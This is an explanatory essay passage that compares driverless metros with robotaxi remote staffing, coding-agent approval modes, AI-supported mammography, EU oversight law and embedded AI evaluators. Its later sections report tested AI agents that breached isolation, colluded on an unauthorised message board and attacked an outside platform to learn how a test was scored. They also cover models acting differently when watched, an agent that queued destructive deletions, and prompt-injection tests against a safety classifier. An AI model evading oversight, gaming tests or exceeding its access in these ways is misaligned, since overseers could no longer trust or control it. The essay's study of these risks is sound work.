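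Tesla removed its staff less visibly than the Delhi metro, where an official gave a date for each stage of the attendants' withdrawal. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, started in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat of each car. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the end of on-board monitors in January 2026, but about seven more months passed before the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) attributes this claim to the founder of a website that tracks the cars. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) is similarly cautious.

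Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, reports that Tesla was testing in New York with somebody in the driver's seat, and that the city's transport department said it therefore needed no permit for autonomous vehicles. London's Docklands railway benefits similarly from its attendants. Khalifeh also writes that Tesla had launched driverless rides in California, which seems inconsistent with the CPUC's list, which does not include Tesla.

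### Forty-three cars to each remote worker

Robotaxis still have remote staff when no one is in the car. When the software cannot find a way forward, or cannot choose one with confidence, it contacts a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. A remote driver, by contrast, operates the car directly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

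Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026) gives the best available staffing figures. In February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. There were fewer cars per agent if only those on the road at the time are counted. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

These figures do not show how much the cars depend on people, because the ratio would be the same whether each agent answered one question an hour or fifty. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

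The companies also told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But in a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The assistant influenced the car and made the outcome worse.

Remote staff are under the most strain when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. If about 70 agents were on duty, as in February, there were nearly 23 stops for each agent, although not every stop would have needed one. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Since July 2026, state rules have required companies to answer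 such calls within 30 seconds.

Vancouver's metro had a similar problem in 2014. But a halted car, unlike a halted train, may block a fire engine, so stopping is less reliably safe on a street than on a metro.

### Bills to keep a person in the truck

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, a rule aimed at trucks rather than taxis. The Teamsters union backed both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate such vehicles.

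The vetoes had little effect at the time because the DMV did not allow driverless trucks of that size on public roads. It lifted the ban in April 2026. A company can now run heavy trucks with nobody on board after testing them for 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. At least 100,000 miles of each must be in California.

New York's subway conductors kept their jobs despite a similar veto, but California's truck drivers had no comparable contract covering the companies developing driverless trucks. Once the DMV changed its rules, state law no longer required a person in the cab. Unions had considerable influence with legislators in both states, which suggests that New York's two-person crews depend more on the contract than on that influence.

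### Crashes, construction zones and the freeway ban

Accidents have affected robotaxis more than metros. On 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by not showing officials the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later closed the service.

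No metro accident described above permanently ended unattended operation on a line. But the alleged concealment makes it hard to tell how much of the penalty was for the crash itself, and Waymo's cars kept running.

In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, or persuade a company to accept limits. The 2026 rules let it restrict where and when cars run, and how many, or require a test driver or other staff on board. The DMV used these powers against Waymo within months.

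Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries.

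California's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and that its city service continued to provide more than half a million rides a week. People therefore returned to the wheel only on freeways, where the software had failed.

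Yokohama's metro needed staff on its trains for only three months after its 2019 accident, which its engineers traced to a broken wire. The DMV has set no end date and wants Waymo to demonstrate that its corrections work. That may be harder than repairing a wire, because construction zones differ from one another and change overnight, and Waymo's corrections after May did not prevent the same kind of mistake in November.

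Waymo's overall safety record did not prevent the ban. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found crash rates lower by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's report that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from past miles are an imperfect guide to the current cars. Even if the averages hold, they are a poor measure of the risk to a road worker behind a line of cones. French metro rules likewise limit how far a good overall record can make up for one serious risk.

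Other companies still removed drivers despite the ban. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that Uber was testing driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area by 24 November, years after the Arizona crash that preceded its withdrawal from the field.

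## Human oversight of AI systems and the limits of the metro comparison

A robotaxi company in California needs a permit to remove its safety driver. Users of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer, can stop supervising each step without a permit by changing a setting, and by 2026 many had done so.

### Approving every command

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked the user to approve each action before taking it. The user was present and could stop any action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time.

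Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that the difference was small. Based on the recorded reasons, few interruptions seem to have been about safety. In 32 percent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

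Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans no longer asked users to approve each action by default. Large corporate customers could opt in to the change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second AI program, called a classifier, instead checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes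 back to asking the user.

By then users were approving 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode would add a check to those sessions, and in the rest it would replace a person who could block any request but rarely did.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Before the change, Anthropic measured how well people supervised. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published totals imply this breakdown:

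| | Tester approved the command | Tester blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allowed it | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier blocked it | 800 | 137 |

This study suggests that a company using both checks would gain little from adding a person to the classifier. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, or about 5 percent. Adding the person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

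The testers also got worse with repetition. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring and is better evidence than exists for railways, where researchers cannot endanger people on the track to measure how many drivers notice.

Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. Auto mode users at its business customers completed about 25 percent more batches of code changes. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and might have looked harder at commands that could damage their own files. But the 97 percent approval rate comes from real work, and suggests that most people do not look very hard there either.

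People did better at review when Claude Code presented a whole plan before starting, as it sometimes does. Users rejected 39 percent of these plans. They may have wanted something different rather than thought the plans were dangerous, but they were clearly reading them. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to systems in live use. On these figures, a stream of small requests would be a poor way to do that.

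### The second reader in Swedish breast screening

Swedish researchers tested a reduction in human oversight much more slowly. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with a system in which software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

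The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported system and 52,872 to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026), or roughly 82 cases compared with 93. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial only had to show that the AI-supported system was not worse by more than a set margin.

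Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI-supported readers found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI support, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If that figure refers to the number of readings, about one examination in eight still had a second reader.

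This is close to one-person operation on a metro, because new equipment took over most of the second person's work and a qualified person still made the decision. The trial did not test reading without any radiologist, so it does not support removing the last one. It did compare the old and new staffing on similar cases, and neither Delhi nor Singapore has published such a comparison for its attendants. The full results came out more than four years after the first women enrolled, and they apply to software from the start of that period.

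### European law on oversight and liability

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and use a stop button or similar control to bring it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

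Like most metro rules, Article 14 specifies a result and usually not a number of staff. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not always apply in policing and border control. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

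These rules do not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. London's Docklands railway has a similar exemption from newer rules on platform doors. AI companies change their products far more often than railways rebuild stations, so the AI exemptions may not last as long.

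New liability rules will arrive sooner. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume a defect if, for example, the company withholds evidence it must disclose, or the product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can rebut the presumption. It remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

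Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. The maker of defective screening software could not pay a patient less on the grounds that a radiologist had also missed the cancer. This makes it harder to use the reviewer as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But a court may reduce the compensation of an injured person who was at fault, and that could include someone who approved the harmful command.

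The directive covers individuals, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes. A business whose coding agent deletes its customer records would have to rely on its contract or other law. So the new rules give makers of coding agents little reason to keep a person approving commands at work, where agents are probably used most.

National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished and that 13 countries, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress.

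### Evaluators inside the companies

As users approve fewer actions, AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine how they build and control their models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and desks.

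OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The work is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

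Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. They used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A railway inspector who saw only the finished train, and never the control centre, would have similar trouble judging the risks of running the line.

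These evaluators do not approve each action, so their work, like a rail regulator's, is not staffed oversight. They also depend on the companies for access and, to some extent, for permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, so readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement.

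OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's new AI safety programme fell far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

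Companies signed that voluntary agreement in September 2026 and, according to Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Like the Washington metro's oversight committee before the Fort Totten collision, the evaluators now working in AI companies cannot give orders. Their influence comes mainly from their access and what they publish.

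### Safe states and open environments

The record of driverless metros depends on conditions that AI systems may not share. Any difference in these conditions can affect how safe it is to remove human overseers, how likely companies are to remove them, or both.

A coding agent usually has a safe state. If it stops before running a command, it doesn't strand passengers in a tunnel as a train might, and the user can restart it later. Screening software also has a safe state, because it can refer a difficult image to a second radiologist, as long as the hospital still employs enough radiologists. When stopping causes little disruption, it is safer to remove people from routine work, and less is lost when a classifier blocks a harmless action.

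But stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Anthropic judged 0.8 percent of the 998,481 actions in its sample, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A few could do serious damage. In one case inside the company, an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors, but the classifier stopped it first. This is a reason to keep careful human review for irreversible actions, even where nobody reviews the rest.

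Metros also run in a closed environment. Barriers and detectors keep people off the track, and engineers can list most of the things that might get onto it. Coding agents work with files, web pages and messages from strangers, some of whom write instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Metros have no close equivalent. A newspaper on the track may set off an alarm, but nobody put it there to interfere with the train.

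Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 percent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. Anthropic paid for the comparison and OpenAI has since updated that mode, so the gap between the companies matters less here than the variation in defences. An open environment is a reason to check every action, but not necessarily to have a human do it, given how few dangerous commands the testers noticed.

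A company can also close off the agent's environment, as metros closed off their tracks with platform doors, by running the agent on an isolated computer with no access to anything valuable. This makes it safer to remove the reviewer, as long as the isolation holds.

### Proof before service

French rules require a new metro system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Anthropic made a similar argument for auto mode, claiming that the classifier did at least as well as people on every measure the company tried. Anthropic had an advantage over metro operators because it could plant a thousand dangerous commands in harmless tests and count how many of them people caught.

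Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. The share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made changes. Apollo deliberately made these attacks harder than ordinary use, so users should not expect the same failure rate.

The comparison from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with human approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

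No outside authority had to accept any of this evidence before the default changed, whereas Nuremberg's conversion needed government approval. Anthropic designed the tests, judged the results and made the decision, although it hired outside firms for some of the testing. An average catch rate also gives every dangerous command the same weight, which the French rules on major accidents would not allow.

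Because measurement is easy, AI companies have a good reason to withdraw reviewers sooner than metros withdrew drivers. They also need no approval to do so, which makes early withdrawal more likely but is no reason to think it is safe.

### The cost of conversion and the people who might object

Converting line 4 in Paris cost about €480 million and took more than seven years from the start of works. Anthropic introduced its new default a week after announcing it on 7 August 2026. Users can switch between modes with a keyboard shortcut, and the company stopped charging most of them for the classifier's extra computing.

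This difference creates strong pressure to remove people early. A metro conversion requires a budget, a contract and usually a public vote, and each gives somebody a chance to ask whether the staff are still needed. Years of mixed running also let later cities learn from earlier ones. A software company can change how a very large number of people supervise its AI systems all at once, before anyone outside the company has studied the effects. The AI Act's oversight duties will start 16 months later than lawmakers first planned.

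Making an agent ask for approval again also takes little work because nothing has to be rebuilt. Claude Code starts asking again automatically after repeated blocks. Yokohama could put drivers back on its trains within days because it still had people who could drive them. If a company has gone years without reviewing an agent's work, its staff might have lost the skill, and reversing the setting would then not restore the old level of oversight.

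Organised staff have so far mattered less for AI oversight than for metros. In New York, a union contract protects the conductor's job, which is to be on the train. Software developers are employed to produce software, and approving an AI's commands gets in the way of that, so they have little reason to defend the approval step. Anthropic found that nearly half of the people using Claude Code at the command line had written rules to let some commands through without a prompt.

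Managers have more veto power than developers. A company's administrator can switch auto mode off for everyone, and Anthropic left its large corporate customers on the old default for longer so that administrators could review the change. Radiologists, as a qualified profession, could probably resist more effectively than individual developers, although in the Swedish trial they did much less of the reading while keeping their authority over the result.

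The lack of a union veto makes human oversight of AI systems more likely to disappear, but the effect could be small, since in the metro record only New York has kept staff mainly because of a contract.

### Accidents that nobody sees

A train crash is public and leaves wreckage for investigators to examine, but many AI errors leave less evidence. A missed breast cancer may appear only a year or two later, and nobody can tell from one case whether a second reader would have found it. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women to compare the two systems. When a coding agent damages a company's data, the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it.

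If fewer AI accidents become known, companies will probably withdraw people sooner and bring them back less often. But accidents had little lasting effect on metro staffing. They mattered more because they led other railways to check their own trains, as the one at Yokohama did. The greater harm from hidden AI accidents is therefore that other companies may not learn to correct the same fault.

### Systems that can recognise a test

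The largest difference is that some AI systems, unlike metro trains, behave better when someone is watching and try to get around their supervisors.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

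Metros have had no accident like this. The closest is probably the Fort Totten collision, where a faulty track circuit failed to detect a train. But being checked did not change how the circuit behaved, and a better test would probably have exposed the fault.

Testing provides weaker evidence about an AI system than about a driverless train if the AI system can tell a test from real use. Suppose a train makes 3,000 test runs without a particular fault. If the tests resemble normal service, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, and more runs without the fault would lower that upper limit. If an AI system can recognize tests, 3,000 good results show how it behaves in tests, and another 30,000 would not remove the doubt about how it behaves in real use.

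The British government's AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to test whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish the simulation from real work (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Apollo Research reports that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, a model's awareness of being tested or supervised affected its behaviour. Training can also make a model increasingly favour whatever the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

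Metro staff have sometimes worked around the rules. Paris drivers drove by hand at busy times when the rules required automatic driving, and the operator of the train that stopped at Fort Totten was doing the same. In this respect, an AI agent is more like a railway's employees than its trains. Railways deal with this partly by supervising staff and partly through the protection layer, which works regardless of what the driver intends.

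An AI company needs a safeguard that is equally independent of the agent's cooperation. Limits on which computers and files the agent can reach are the closest equivalent, but they can fail, as they did for OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated. A classifier adds another check, but it is an AI model making a judgement rather than calculating braking distance as a metro's safety system does.

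If an AI system can recognise tests, that is a reason to oversee it for longer than a metro operator would oversee a driverless train. It is a weak reason to have a person approve each command, because that person sees only one action at a time and might approve every step of a harmful plan if each step looked harmless. People who can examine the agent's reasoning, compare many sessions and limit its access have a better chance of noticing such a plan. Companies may not pay for enough of this work, since it does not make their products faster.

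### Whether the metro record is worth using

The best reason to use the metro comparison is that few other technologies have so long a history of people staying on after machines could work alone. Metro operators removed staff from some lines and kept them on others with much the same equipment, which makes it possible to look for causes other than technical ability. Like metro operators, AI companies deal with regulators, courts, insurers and employees, and have to decide who will respond when something fails.

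The findings about people apply particularly well to AI systems because they do not depend on the machine being a train. The drivers at Stratford and the testers in Anthropic's study could all have intervened, but most did not.

The case against applying the metro record to AI is that it covers perhaps a dozen well-documented cities, and nearly all of its reassuring results come from trains with a separate, well-tested protection layer. A train also does one job on one track for decades, whereas an AI model may write software and sort medical records on the same day, and its maker may replace it within months. A city that wanted to remove its drivers had years to notice a mistake, while a software company can decide to remove human oversight in a week. The most serious difference is that an AI model might pass its tests because it detected that it was being tested, a possibility that metro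 operators never had to consider with trains.

That last objection rules out using forty years of safe driverless trains as evidence that an AI system will be safe without supervision, because the trains rely on a protection layer that most AI systems lack. The objection is much weaker against using the record to study employers, regulators and unions, who have the same reasons to save money, avoid blame or protect jobs whether the machine is a train or an AI model.
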